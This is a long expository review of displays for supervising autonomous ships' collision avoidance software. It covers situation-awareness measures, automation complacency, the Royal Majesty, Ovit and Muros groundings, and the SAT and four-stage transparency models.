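# Displays for supervising autonomous ships, and whether transparency improves situation awareness and fault detection

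## The task of supervising an automated ship, and what situation awareness means

On an autonomous ship, software does some or all of the navigating that bridge officers have traditionally done: following the planned route, watching for other traffic and keeping clear of it. In most designs a person still watches the software and can overrule it. This supervisor may be on the ship's own bridge or ashore in a remote operation centre, a control room for monitoring or steering ships over a data link. The supervisor mainly watches the collision avoidance system, software that detects other vessels, judges whether any poses a risk of collision, and plans or carries out a manoeuvre. Some ships carry a decision aid, which only recommends a manoeuvre and leaves the decision to the officer.

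Supervisors follow all this on a radar or chart display. An ordinary display shows the traffic and the track of own ship, the mariner's term for the vessel in one's charge. A transparency display also shows what the software is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of such displays across several industries, describes the aim as letting people "see into" the automation. Designers hope this will help supervisors understand the software better and notice more quickly when it is wrong. A display could improve understanding without speeding up fault detection, so each benefit needs its own evidence.

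### What the supervisor does

An officer on a conventional bridge looks out the window and uses three instruments. Radar sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to measure the range and bearing of objects, and a tracking function estimates the objects' course and speed from successive echoes. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed. Its data are only as accurate as the sender's instruments, and a small boat without a transponder does not appear on AIS. The electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows the ship's position and planned route on a chart and can overlay radar and AIS targets.

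Once software steers the ship and assesses the traffic, the officer's job is reduced to monitoring, intervening when necessary and, for the largest part, judging whether the software's assessment is right. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a simulator in which students practise assessing traffic by hand. They identify the vessel that poses a risk and report its range, its bearing, how fast the bearing is drifting, which way the vessel is pointing, how close it will come and when, and what their own ship should do about it. A supervisor has to form much the same picture without being required to build it step by step, and then compare it with the software's version.

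Supervisors ashore do this with less information. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) lists a reduced field of view, no physical feedback from the ship, communication delays, and poor workstation ergonomics. A remote supervisor who doubts one screen can usually only check another, which may use the same sensors, whereas an officer on board can look out the window.

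Someone has to watch a ship's software even after it has passed its tests, partly because nobody can test it exhaustively. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that a ship's systems can fail through their interactions even when each works correctly by itself. Their method trains a program to steer simulated ships into the path of a vessel with a collision avoidance system, looking for cases in which the system fails. Such a search can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. The other reason is legal. The collision regulations require mariners to allow for special circumstances, and to depart from the ordinary rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

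### The rules, and one encounter

The regulations date from 1972 and are maintained by the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that has also drawn up a code for autonomous ships. NOAA, the US ocean agency, reprints them in its handbook *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*. When two power-driven ships meet head-on or nearly head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. A ship coming up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam is overtaking, and keeps clear of the ship ahead. When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids passing ahead.

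The give-way ship must take early and substantial action, while the stand-on ship keeps its course and speed. The stand-on ship may manoeuvre once the give-way ship is clearly failing to act, and must do so when the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. These rules apply only to ships in sight of one another. In fog neither ship is the stand-on ship, and a ship that finds a risk of collision by radar alone must take avoiding action in ample time.

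Mariners can use judgement to interpret words like "nearly reciprocal", but software needs a numerical threshold. The monitoring software in *Staying on Spec* (2026) treats an approach from within 10 degrees of the bow as head-on and one from farther round to the right as crossing. So both ships must turn if the target is 9 degrees off the starboard bow, but only one must turn if it is 11 degrees off. Near such a boundary, a supervisor and a collision avoidance system can disagree without either making an error, which makes real faults harder to detect.

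Under the regulations, there is a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, a test that needs no computer. Displays add two numbers, the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time until the ships reach it (TCPA).

Take a single encounter in clear weather. Own ship is heading north at 12 knots. A target lies 4 nautical miles to the east and 5 to the north, heading west at 12 knots. Its range is 6.4 miles and its bearing 039 degrees, on own ship's starboard bow. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, give the standard formulas in vector form. Let p be the target's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity relative to own ship. If both ships hold their course and speed, then

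TCPA = −(p · v) / |v|²

CPA = |v × p| / |v|

The first formula gives the time at which the ships are closest. The second gives the perpendicular distance from own ship to the target's line of motion relative to own ship. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, p is (4, 5). The relative velocity v is the target's velocity minus own ship's, (−12, 0) − (0, 12), or (−12, −12). The dot product p · v is 4 × (−12) + 5 × (−12) = −108, and |v|² is 144 + 144 = 288. TCPA is therefore 108/288 of an hour, or 22.5 minutes. The cross product v × p is (−12) × 5 − (−12) × 4 = −12. Dividing its magnitude, 12, by |v|, 16.97, gives a CPA of 0.71 nautical miles.

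The target will cross one mile ahead of own ship after 20 minutes, and the ships will be closest two and a half minutes later. Own ship must give way because the target is to starboard. The bearing test is consistent with this, but an officer could misread it because the bearing changes by less than two degrees over the first five minutes.

If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, the CPA rises to 2.3 miles, compared with only 1.2 miles if it makes the same turn after 15 minutes (both figures treat the turn as instantaneous). A supervisor who notices late that the software has not manoeuvred can still fix the problem, but with about half the margin.

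Collision avoidance systems commonly raise an alert when CPA and TCPA both fall below preset limits. With limits of 1 mile and 15 minutes, the alert in this encounter would come after seven and a half minutes, at a range of 4.3 miles. With a CPA limit of half a mile, the system would give no alert, even when working as configured. CPA and TCPA also need to be read together. Dietrich and colleagues note that a negative TCPA means the closest approach has already passed, so a small CPA alone does not indicate a future collision. Both formulas assume that the ships hold their course and speed, but *CPA Calculation Method Based on AIS Position Prediction* points out that ships change both as they approach one another, often in response to each other.

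Radars draw a target's motion as an arrow in one of two modes, and an officer who forgets which mode the radar is in will misjudge where the target is heading. *Relative Vector and True Vector*, a page from a radar maker's manual on ManualsLib, explains that the relative arrow lets the navigator see the risk of collision at a glance, while the true arrow shows the other ship's actual course and speed. In this encounter, the true arrow points west and the relative arrow points south-west, passing close to own ship.

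### Three levels of awareness

The supervisor needs what researchers call situation awareness. In Mica Endsley's 1995 account, the most widely used, it has three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. On an automated ship, the supervisor needs all three levels for the software as well as the traffic.

| Level | Asked about the traffic | Asked about the software |
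|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Where is the target, and what are its course and speed? | Has the system detected the target, and what course and speed has it assigned to it? |
| 2. Understanding | Is there a risk of collision, and which ship gives way? | Has the system classed this as a crossing in which own ship gives way? |
| 3. Projection | Where will the two ships be in 20 minutes if neither turns? | What manoeuvre will the system make, when, and how far apart will the ships then pass? |

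An ordinary display helps with the middle column, while transparency displays are meant to help with the right-hand column. Several models of transparency take their structure from Endsley's levels.

Suppose a fault leads the system to track the target at 16 knots instead of 12. The formulas then give a CPA of 1.6 miles. Because this is above the 1-mile limit, the system finds no threat and holds its course. A good transparency display would show the target moving west at 16 knots, a predicted passing distance of 1.6 miles and no planned manoeuvre. A supervisor who read it carefully could answer every question in the right-hand column correctly and still not know that anything was wrong. To discover the problem, the supervisor has to compare the display with something else, such as a separate radar track or the view from the window. Noticing the mismatch is fault recognition, and working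 out that the speed estimate is wrong is fault diagnosis. Transparency might help with both by showing the wrong speed on the screen, but only if someone questions it.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, collects objections to Endsley's scheme. One critic called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others argue that perceiving, understanding and projecting are too intertwined to separate, because expectations guide where people look and what they see revises those expectations. A third group holds that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and instruments, not to any one person. This objection has some force in a remote operation centre, where a colleague may have some of the relevant knowledge and some may be on a screen that nobody is looking at. Still, all 14 reviews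 refer to the three levels, and they work as a checklist of questions to ask a supervisor.

### Measuring awareness and workload

The best-supported way to ask those questions is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Experimenters freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, ask the participant about the situation at all three levels, and score the answers against those of experts with full knowledge. According to Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected the differences researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with proper freezes, adequate samples and separate analysis of each level or question. For a rival method, which asks questions one at a time while the task continues, the figure was 64%.

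SAGAT hardly works outside a simulator, because a real ship cannot be frozen, and it covers only what the experimenter thought to ask. The reviews disagree about whether the freezes disturb the task, although none of the 11 studies that checked found harm to performance or workload. A question such as "Is the system tracking the target correctly?" can also prompt a check that the participant might never have made, so a high SAGAT score does not show that a supervisor would notice a fault unprompted. To test that, researchers have to introduce a fault, ask nothing about it, and record who reports it and how soon.

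Questionnaires are easier to administer. Participants rate their own awareness after the session, most often using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Moens and colleagues find that in most studies these ratings do not correlate significantly with scores from probe methods such as SAGAT. They do correlate with confidence and workload, and success or failure at the task can affect them. This is a serious weakness for studying fault detection, because a supervisor who has missed a fault has no reason to feel unaware.

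Eye tracking shows where people look, continuously and without interrupting them. It captures perception but little else, since someone can look straight at a wrong number and accept it. Moens and colleagues report that four of ten studies comparing eye movements with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation. Eye movements also change with workload, emotion and the task.

None of the 14 reviews dealt specifically with shipping. *Eye Tracking for Assessment of Situational Awareness in Bridge Resource Management Training* (2019) reports that instructors in bridge training rely mainly on observers' ratings and on performance. Performance is what ultimately matters at sea, but it is a poor measure of awareness, because an officer may understand a situation perfectly and still handle it badly, or may be unaware of a problem and avoid it by luck.

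A transparency display gives the supervisor more to read, which can increase mental workload, the effort a task demands of a person. Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that matters more to their idea of workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average.

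Sandra Hart, who developed the NASA-TLX workload scale with Lowell Staveland, reviewed 550 studies in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) and judged the scale easy to use and reliably sensitive. She also noted that a demanding task just before can shift the ratings, and that there is no agreed "redline" above which workload is too high. A monitoring task that looks undemanding can also produce very high ratings, because staying alert through boredom is hard work. A supervisor's high score could therefore come from having too much to do or too little.

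Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) were more critical of NASA-TLX in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*. They found no agreed definition of mental workload and cited a review that counted 68. In their own experiment on a computer task, they found little evidence that NASA-TLX agreed with a second workload questionnaire, or that either was sensitive to the differences of interest. Their result does not rule out using the scale here, because Hart's survey drew heavily on aviation and similar work, which is closer to ship navigation than the tasks Babaei and colleagues had in mind. But it does make "no increase in workload" on NASA-TLX weak evidence that an extra layer of information does not burden the supervisor.

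### Why monitoring is hard

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, "to monitor" or "to take over". *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* quotes her and adds that operators become less attentive and vigilant, lose awareness of the situation, and get worse at both detecting errors and taking control. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It also affects operators who do notice a failure. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) notes that they may struggle to find the source and choose the right response. On a ship, for example, an officer may see own ship holding its course towards a crossing target and be unable to tell whether the system has missed the target, has misjudged it, or is about to turn.

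*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) summarises an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which ranked systems by how much they do, from gathering information to analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. As automation increased, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the effect carries over to ships, a collision avoidance system that manoeuvres by itself should leave its supervisor worse prepared for a failure than one that only recommends manoeuvres.

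The more reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. Van de Merwe and colleagues discuss this problem, which the literature calls the automation conundrum. Much of the cause seems to be complacency, which here means checking less often than one should and missing failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nothing explains the automation's behaviour, which is one reason to expect transparency to help. It also cites an experiment that varied reliability. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

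Complacency may not fully explain why people check automation less often. Their minds also wander, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) connects this with the out-of-the-loop problem. A follow-up, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), found that how much people's minds wandered did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This does not contradict the finding on missed failures, since complacency and mind wandering can both reduce checking, but it suggests that some mind wandering comes with the job of watching and would persist however reliable the software had been.

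The conundrum also affects how far one can trust experiments on it. A supervisor at sea might go months without meeting a serious fault, but an experimenter has to plant one in a short session. If people check less carefully because faults are rare, simulator studies will tend to overstate how often a working supervisor would notice one.

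## Accidents in which crews missed a navigation fault

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The weather was clear, the officers held the right certificates, and only one piece of navigation equipment had failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The officers had much the same job as a supervisor of an autonomous ship, although the autopilot only followed a programmed track and did not manoeuvre to avoid other vessels.

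### How the Royal Majesty lost its position

The autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. The receiver's antenna cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge and began to come away from its connector about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. The board could not establish why. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which moved the last known position forward using the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from the ship's log. It did not account for the sideways push of wind and current. The wind blew from the east-northeast, almost square onto the ship's starboard side, and the ship drifted slowly west of its track.

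The receiver gave four signals that it had lost the satellites, and none of them had any effect:

- It chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and nobody noticed.
- It showed the codes "SOL" (no satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in very small letters on its own screen, where they stayed for the rest of the voyage.
- It marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's maker had not programmed it to read that mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop sending.
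- It closed a switch that could set off an external alarm. The installer had not connected one.

The autopilot also ran a separate dead-reckoning calculation and sounded a loud alarm if the result differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Normally this compared an estimated position with a measured one. After the cable failed, both positions were estimates from the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

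The fault lasted about 33 hours (the board's figure of more than 34 fits the whole voyage). Over that time the drift averaged half a knot, too slow for anyone to feel. The main console's electronic map showed the ship on its planned track, as it would have on a normal voyage. One device on the bridge did record the fault, an automatic logger on the rear wall that took its data from the GPS receiver. It printed courses of 197 and 000 degrees while the ship was steering about 336, but only the investigators made use of the printout.

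### What the officers saw

Most of the cues came in the last few hours, as the ship approached land.

| Time on 10 June | What there was to see or hear | What the officer on watch made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | "SOL" and "DR" next to the position on the GPS screen | Copied the position onto the paper chart and did not notice the codes |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target where the map showed the first buoy of the Boston traffic lane | Took it for that buoy. It was probably a different one, marking a wreck, and glare from the sunset hid it from view |
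| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | Acknowledged the reports. The red lights were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lane |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a "cruise boat" and gave its position | Did not respond, if he heard it. The position was about 17 miles from where he believed he was |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy had not appeared | Supposed that the radar had missed it, and told the master he had seen it |
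| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report |
| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | Switched to manual steering. The ship grounded five minutes later |

One of two other instruments that could have exposed the error was Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap was about 14 miles by then, so he must have misread the figures or misremembered the check. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

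The other instrument was the echo sounder, which measures the depth of water under the ship. Its alarm should have been set to sound at 3 metres under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbour. Set to 3 metres, it might have given 40 minutes' warning.

A message on the main console that the position was now an estimate would have helped the officers most. They knew what "DR" meant and noticed it as soon as they checked the receiver after the grounding. The next most helpful change would have been to show the GPS and Loran-C positions together on the map, where the gap between them would have grown all day. The autopilot could accept only one source at a time and could not compare or display both.

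### Officers or design

The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". It listed their overreliance on the automation as the first probable cause, followed by the cruise line's failure to train them, the deficient design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues.

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retold the voyage from the crew's side and argued that such findings describe what the officers should have done without explaining what they did. They distinguish between data that are available and data that people can observe in practice. "DR" was available throughout, but in letters about a sixth the size of the position figures, on a small screen behind a curtain. Officers went there to read a position, and the screen showed one. Lützhöft and Dekker judge an indication by whether it helps people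 see something they did not expect, and the GPS screen failed that test.

Experience had also led the officers to believe that GPS trouble would always be obvious, so a steady map seemed correct to them. The ship's superstructure used to block the satellite signals for a few minutes at a time, which made the map jump around and usually set off the position alarm. The crew called this "chopping", and moving the antenna four months before the accident had largely cured it. The board used the term "primary/backup inversion" for a similar problem, in which crews rely on a backup alarm and stop checking the primary indicator.

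Lützhöft and Dekker also find ordinary reasons for most of the other lapses. The second officer had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which is normal practice near a coast but took Nantucket off the screen. The master had visited the bridge repeatedly and corrected nothing, which the officers may have taken as approval. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that, to the second officer, the missing buoy was a small anomaly and the first of the evening. Readers of the table above see a string of warnings because they know how the voyage ended. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it.

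Some of their explanations are weaker. They suggest that the chirp went unheard because departure is a busy time, but the harbour pilot had left at about 12:30, more than 20 minutes before the first interruption. They say it was nearly impossible to tell what the difference between two sets of coordinates meant without plotting them. That may be true of a one-mile difference, but it is hard to accept for 14 miles. They also suggest that the second officer may have reported the buoy to mean that the ship had passed the buoy's position. But the master had asked whether he had seen it, and the false answer deprived the master of a chance to check. An analyst who assumes that people act reasonably given what they know will nearly always find a reason for what they did.

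The two accounts differ less than Lützhöft and Dekker suggest. The board criticised the design at length, and concluded that the ship would probably not have grounded if the automation had been properly fitted to its users. But Lützhöft and Dekker's reading is more useful for designing displays, because three watch officers and a master all missed the same two codes over 33 hours, which is hard to put down to one careless person.

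They recommend displays that highlight changes, help operators anticipate events, and turn calculations into patterns that people can take in at a glance. On the Royal Majesty, highlighting changes would have marked the moment when the receiver switched to dead reckoning, and a visual pattern could have shown two position tracks diverging. A display of the ship's future track would not have helped by itself, because it would have been calculated from the false position and shown the ship following the traffic lane to Boston.

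### Settings and alarms on electronic charts

Most large ships now navigate by ECDIS, which can display far more than the Royal Majesty's map and has many more alarms. In groundings since 2008, the British and Danish marine accident investigators (MAIB and DMAIB) had repeatedly found crews using ECDIS in ways its designers had not intended. For their joint *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), they interviewed 155 users and observed work on 31 ships in European waters in 2018 to learn whether this was common.

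Users agreed that seeing the ship's position in real time made navigation safer, but they were much less happy with the alarms. One of the main alarms sounds when the ship is about to cross the safety contour, a depth line that the officer chooses to separate safe water from unsafe. But an electronic chart contains only certain depth lines, and often none suits the ship, so the alarm goes off in water that is deep enough. In a joint statement in the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), the two chief investigators said that false alarms had eroded confidence in the warnings and that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts.

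These habits probably do little harm in a harbour channel, where a pilot is on board and everyone is looking out of the window. But MAIB and DMAIB point out that crews in accident reports also disabled or ignored alarms on coastal and open-sea passages, where alarms are rarer and a lone officer may not be looking at the screen. Ocean Autonomy's *When technology takes the night watch*, an article on Norwegian research into bridge design, describes a ship on which an alarm sounded every five minutes. The first officer had to leave the lookout position and walk to the back of the bridge to silence it, and eventually stopped checking what it was for.

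After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them. Such an alarm would probably have prevented the accident, because losing the satellite signal was rare and serious. But if the same rule applies to every shallow patch on a chart, officers learn to silence the alarm without looking.

Settings also determine what officers see. A paper chart shows everyone the same information, whereas on ECDIS, as the investigators put it, "what you get is what you set". Poor settings can leave a danger off the screen or hide it in clutter. Many users in the study were reluctant to change settings because they were unsure what would happen. The problem persists. Admiralty (2026), the British chart publisher, cites a recent report by the insurer NorthStandard that over two-thirds of bridge teams do not know how to set the safety contour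 correctly.

The investigators also found that most officers had no formal training in detecting, diagnosing and responding to ECDIS malfunctions. When ships held drills, these were usually tabletop discussions, because masters did not want to disconnect equipment such as the GPS. Many officers on highly integrated bridges could not explain which sensors the system needed and which it merely displayed. This did not affect their daily work, but it would slow their response to a failure.

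Two groundings illustrate the findings about alarms. In 2013 the chemical tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait. Offshore Energy's *MAIB*, a news summary of the British investigation, reports that an inexperienced junior officer had planned a route straight over the bank and that the master had not checked it. The audible alarm was off, and the officer on watch, who was following the track on the screen, took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

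In December 2016 the cargo ship Muros grounded on Haisborough Sand, off the English coast, after the officer on watch had changed the route at the master's direction. *ECDIS-related accidents and the human element*, by the insurer UK P&I Club, reports that investigators found the ECDIS's audible alarm not working and its guard zone, which scans for dangers ahead, inactive. The deck officers could not change the depth settings because they did not have the password. The system's route check gave over 3,000 warnings, including one about the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. The second officer did not routinely use the check, and even if he had, that warning would have taken time to find among so many. According to gCaptain (2017), the British investigators concluded that the crew's safeguards against grounding were "either overlooked, disabled or ignored", and that the officer was probably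 not fully alert.

On both ships the position was correct but the route was wrong, so an officer who checked only whether the ship was on its track would not have noticed a problem. A display that compared the depth of water along the route with the depth the ship needed, and marked the route line where it crossed the bank, would have exposed the error. The Muros's ECDIS had already made that comparison, but the result was one entry in a very long list.

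### Why accident reports cannot give rates

Kaci and Sharma (2026), in *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, studied 30 groundings since 2012, mostly from British reports. They identified 569 moments at which someone's action or inaction affected the ship's safety, coded each for factors such as fatigue or ignored warnings, and used statistical methods to find which factors occurred together. The two combinations that stood out were "passive navigation", in which a lone officer relies on the automation, leaves information unused and fails to act, and "overloaded navigation", in which a busy team communicates badly and acts too late, sometimes because junior officers hesitate to challenge senior ones.

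The first pattern fits the Ovit, and it fits the Royal Majesty apart from the two lookouts whose reports the second officer set aside. But Kaci and Sharma go too far in saying their analysis has proven that groundings are not random events. Their sample contains no safe voyages, so they cannot show that passive navigation is more common before groundings than on voyages that end safely. The 569 moments also come from only 30 accidents, and the investigators knew how each one ended.

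Accident reports can't show how often crews miss a navigation fault, because nobody knows how many other crews have caught a similar fault in time. The Royal Majesty's officers had dealt with earlier losses of satellite signal using the same receiver and the same small screen, and those episodes are on record only because the ship later ran aground. To estimate how often officers miss a fault, researchers have to give the same one, such as a simulated gyrocompass failure, to many officers and count. Accident reports also can't establish what a better display would have done. The NTSB's judgement that a louder alarm would have alerted the Royal Majesty's crew is very plausible, but the accident can't confirm it because the crew had no such alarm.

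### Faults that produce no alarm

Equipment on the Royal Majesty had detected the critical problem, and the Muros's ECDIS could identify the danger in the ship's route. Better displays could have made both problems clear to the crews. Other faults produce no evidence inside the system. A chart may show a rock in the wrong place, or satellite positions may become inaccurate without warning, sometimes because someone is transmitting false signals. The software then has a position that looks valid and no data that contradicts it.

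Only independent evidence can reveal such a fault. An officer can lay the radar picture over the chart to see whether the coastline matches, compare the measured depth with the charted one, or look out of the window. MAIB and DMAIB found that officers seldom discover a discrepancy this way, so some see the checks as counterproductive. Only officers who had experienced faulty chart data or an unannounced loss of satellite positioning fully appreciated the reason for the checks. The investigators suggest that ECDIS could eventually make the comparison itself, using several satellite systems and transmitters on land. It could then report some faults it now cannot detect, unless all the sources failed together.

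A transparency display would have the same limit, as in the earlier example of a target tracked at the wrong speed. Suppose the Royal Majesty's autopilot had shown all its reasoning, with one transparency layer (a group of display elements covering one stage of the processing) for its inputs and another for its plans. The officers would have read that the position came from the GPS receiver, that the ship was within 200 metres of its track, and that the autopilot would hold its course for Boston. To expose the fault, the input layer would also have had to show whether the GPS position was measured or estimated, and the designers had not programmed the autopilot to check this.

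## Transparency models and what they predict

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. In the first, people see through the automation, which works so smoothly that they notice only the task. Van de Merwe and colleagues give the example of a remotely operated robot with so little delay, and such good feedback, that its operator seems to handle objects directly. In the second, which is the sense used for ship displays, people see into the automation because a display shows them what it is doing and why.

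The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers choose wrongly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US nuclear industry, treats the aircraft as a see-through design. Its larger engines, mounted farther forward and higher on the wing, made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. To make it handle like older 737s, Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle. Pilots had no display of what the software was doing, and the flight manual did not mention it. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered the software and the pilots struggled to counteract it. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

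Skraaning and colleagues see little reason for some automation to be transparent. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, corrects skids and saves many lives without showing drivers how it works. But a ship's supervisor, unlike a driver using stability control, is expected to overrule the software when it goes wrong.

### The SAT model

The best-known account of what a see-into display should contain comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, were designing displays for soldiers who work with robots and planning software, which they call agents. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information into three levels:

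- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. On a ship, this includes a planned turn.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning and the constraints it has considered, such as shallow water that rules out a turn to port.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty. On a ship, this includes the passing distance after the turn.

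One display they describe, for software that sends unmanned vehicles to a target, presents level 2 information without text. The size of each vehicle's icon represents how soon the vehicle could arrive, and the icon's opacity represents how well its equipment suits the mission. If the software doesn't choose the nearest vehicle, the operator can see from a faint icon that the vehicle's equipment is poorly suited to the mission.

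Chen and colleagues adapted the SAT levels from Endsley's levels of perception, understanding and projection. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about a situation, while the SAT levels describe what a display shows about an agent. The SAT levels also need not build on one another as Endsley's do. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. Experimenters have nevertheless tended to add the levels cumulatively, comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2, and then with all three. This design can't show whether level 3 would be just as useful without level 2.

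The boundaries between levels are also unclear. Chen and colleagues put an agent's record of past performance under both level 2 and level 3. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the model, describes a display for a robot that carries a squad's supplies. The level 1 version showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, and the level 2 version added the top "motivator" behind its actions, which sounds like much the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues found similar inconsistencies within and between displays, and argue that these inconsistencies make the model hard to test.

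### The four-stage model

Research on ship displays also draws on an older model. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided an automated system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They wanted to help engineers decide how far to automate each stage. In the talk *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, van de Merwe (2023) proposed that designers could use the same stages to decide what to show the supervisor. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) bases its transparency layers for ships on this model.

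The two models often sort the same item differently. The items below, which a display might show in the crossing encounter described earlier, are sorted by one reasonable reading of each model.

| Item on the display | SAT level | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The target is moving west at 12 knots | 1 | Acquiring information |
| Own ship gives way, because the target is crossing from starboard | 2 | Analysing information |
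| Own ship will turn 30 degrees to starboard | 1 | Selecting a decision |
| The ships will then pass 2.3 miles apart | 3 | Selecting a decision |
| The target's speed is uncertain | 3 | Acquiring information |
| Own ship has begun to turn | 1 | Carrying out the decision |

The planned turn belongs to the lowest SAT level but to the third of the four stages. A minimal display based on SAT would therefore show the plan, while one based on the first stage would show sensor data but no plan. Two experiments on "low transparency" could use quite different displays.

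The second-to-last item, the uncertain speed, is the one that matters for detecting faults. In the 2014 model, uncertainty appears only in connection with predictions, and the 2018 update puts uncertainty in general at level 3. In an experiment with the supply robot, only the fullest version of the display showed the robot's level of certainty about its surroundings. In the four-stage model, uncertainty about a sensor belongs with the sensor's data. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, goes further and describes uncertainty at every step: in the data, in their interpretation, in the prediction and in whether the chosen action will work. This arrangement would better serve a supervisor looking for a faulty sensor, because the warning would appear next to the number it concerns.

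### Three predictions

Neither model establishes whether a transparency display will help. Such a display could plausibly bring a benefit, a drawback or a new danger, and each would produce different results in an experiment.

| Prediction | Why it might be true | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness improves at no cost | The display supplies what supervisors would otherwise have to work out | Better answers about the system and the traffic, with no rise in workload or response time |
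| Workload and delay increase | Supervisors have more to read and interpret | Higher workload ratings or slower responses to the same traffic |
| Trust rises and people check less | A plan with reasons looks more credible, whether or not it is right | Fewer checks of other sources, more wrong advice accepted, or fewer planted faults reported |

A display might improve operators' awareness but also slow them down, or it might help them understand the software's plan better while making them less inclined to question it.

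Van de Merwe and colleagues use "free lunch" for the hope that transparency could ease the automation conundrum without giving up the benefits of automation. The supply-robot experiment offers some support. People who saw all three SAT levels understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better than those who saw only the first two, and workload ratings did not differ. But the differences in awareness were modest, accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in scores. Oddly, adding predictions, a level 3 item, also improved understanding of the robot's reasoning, which level 2 is supposed to support.

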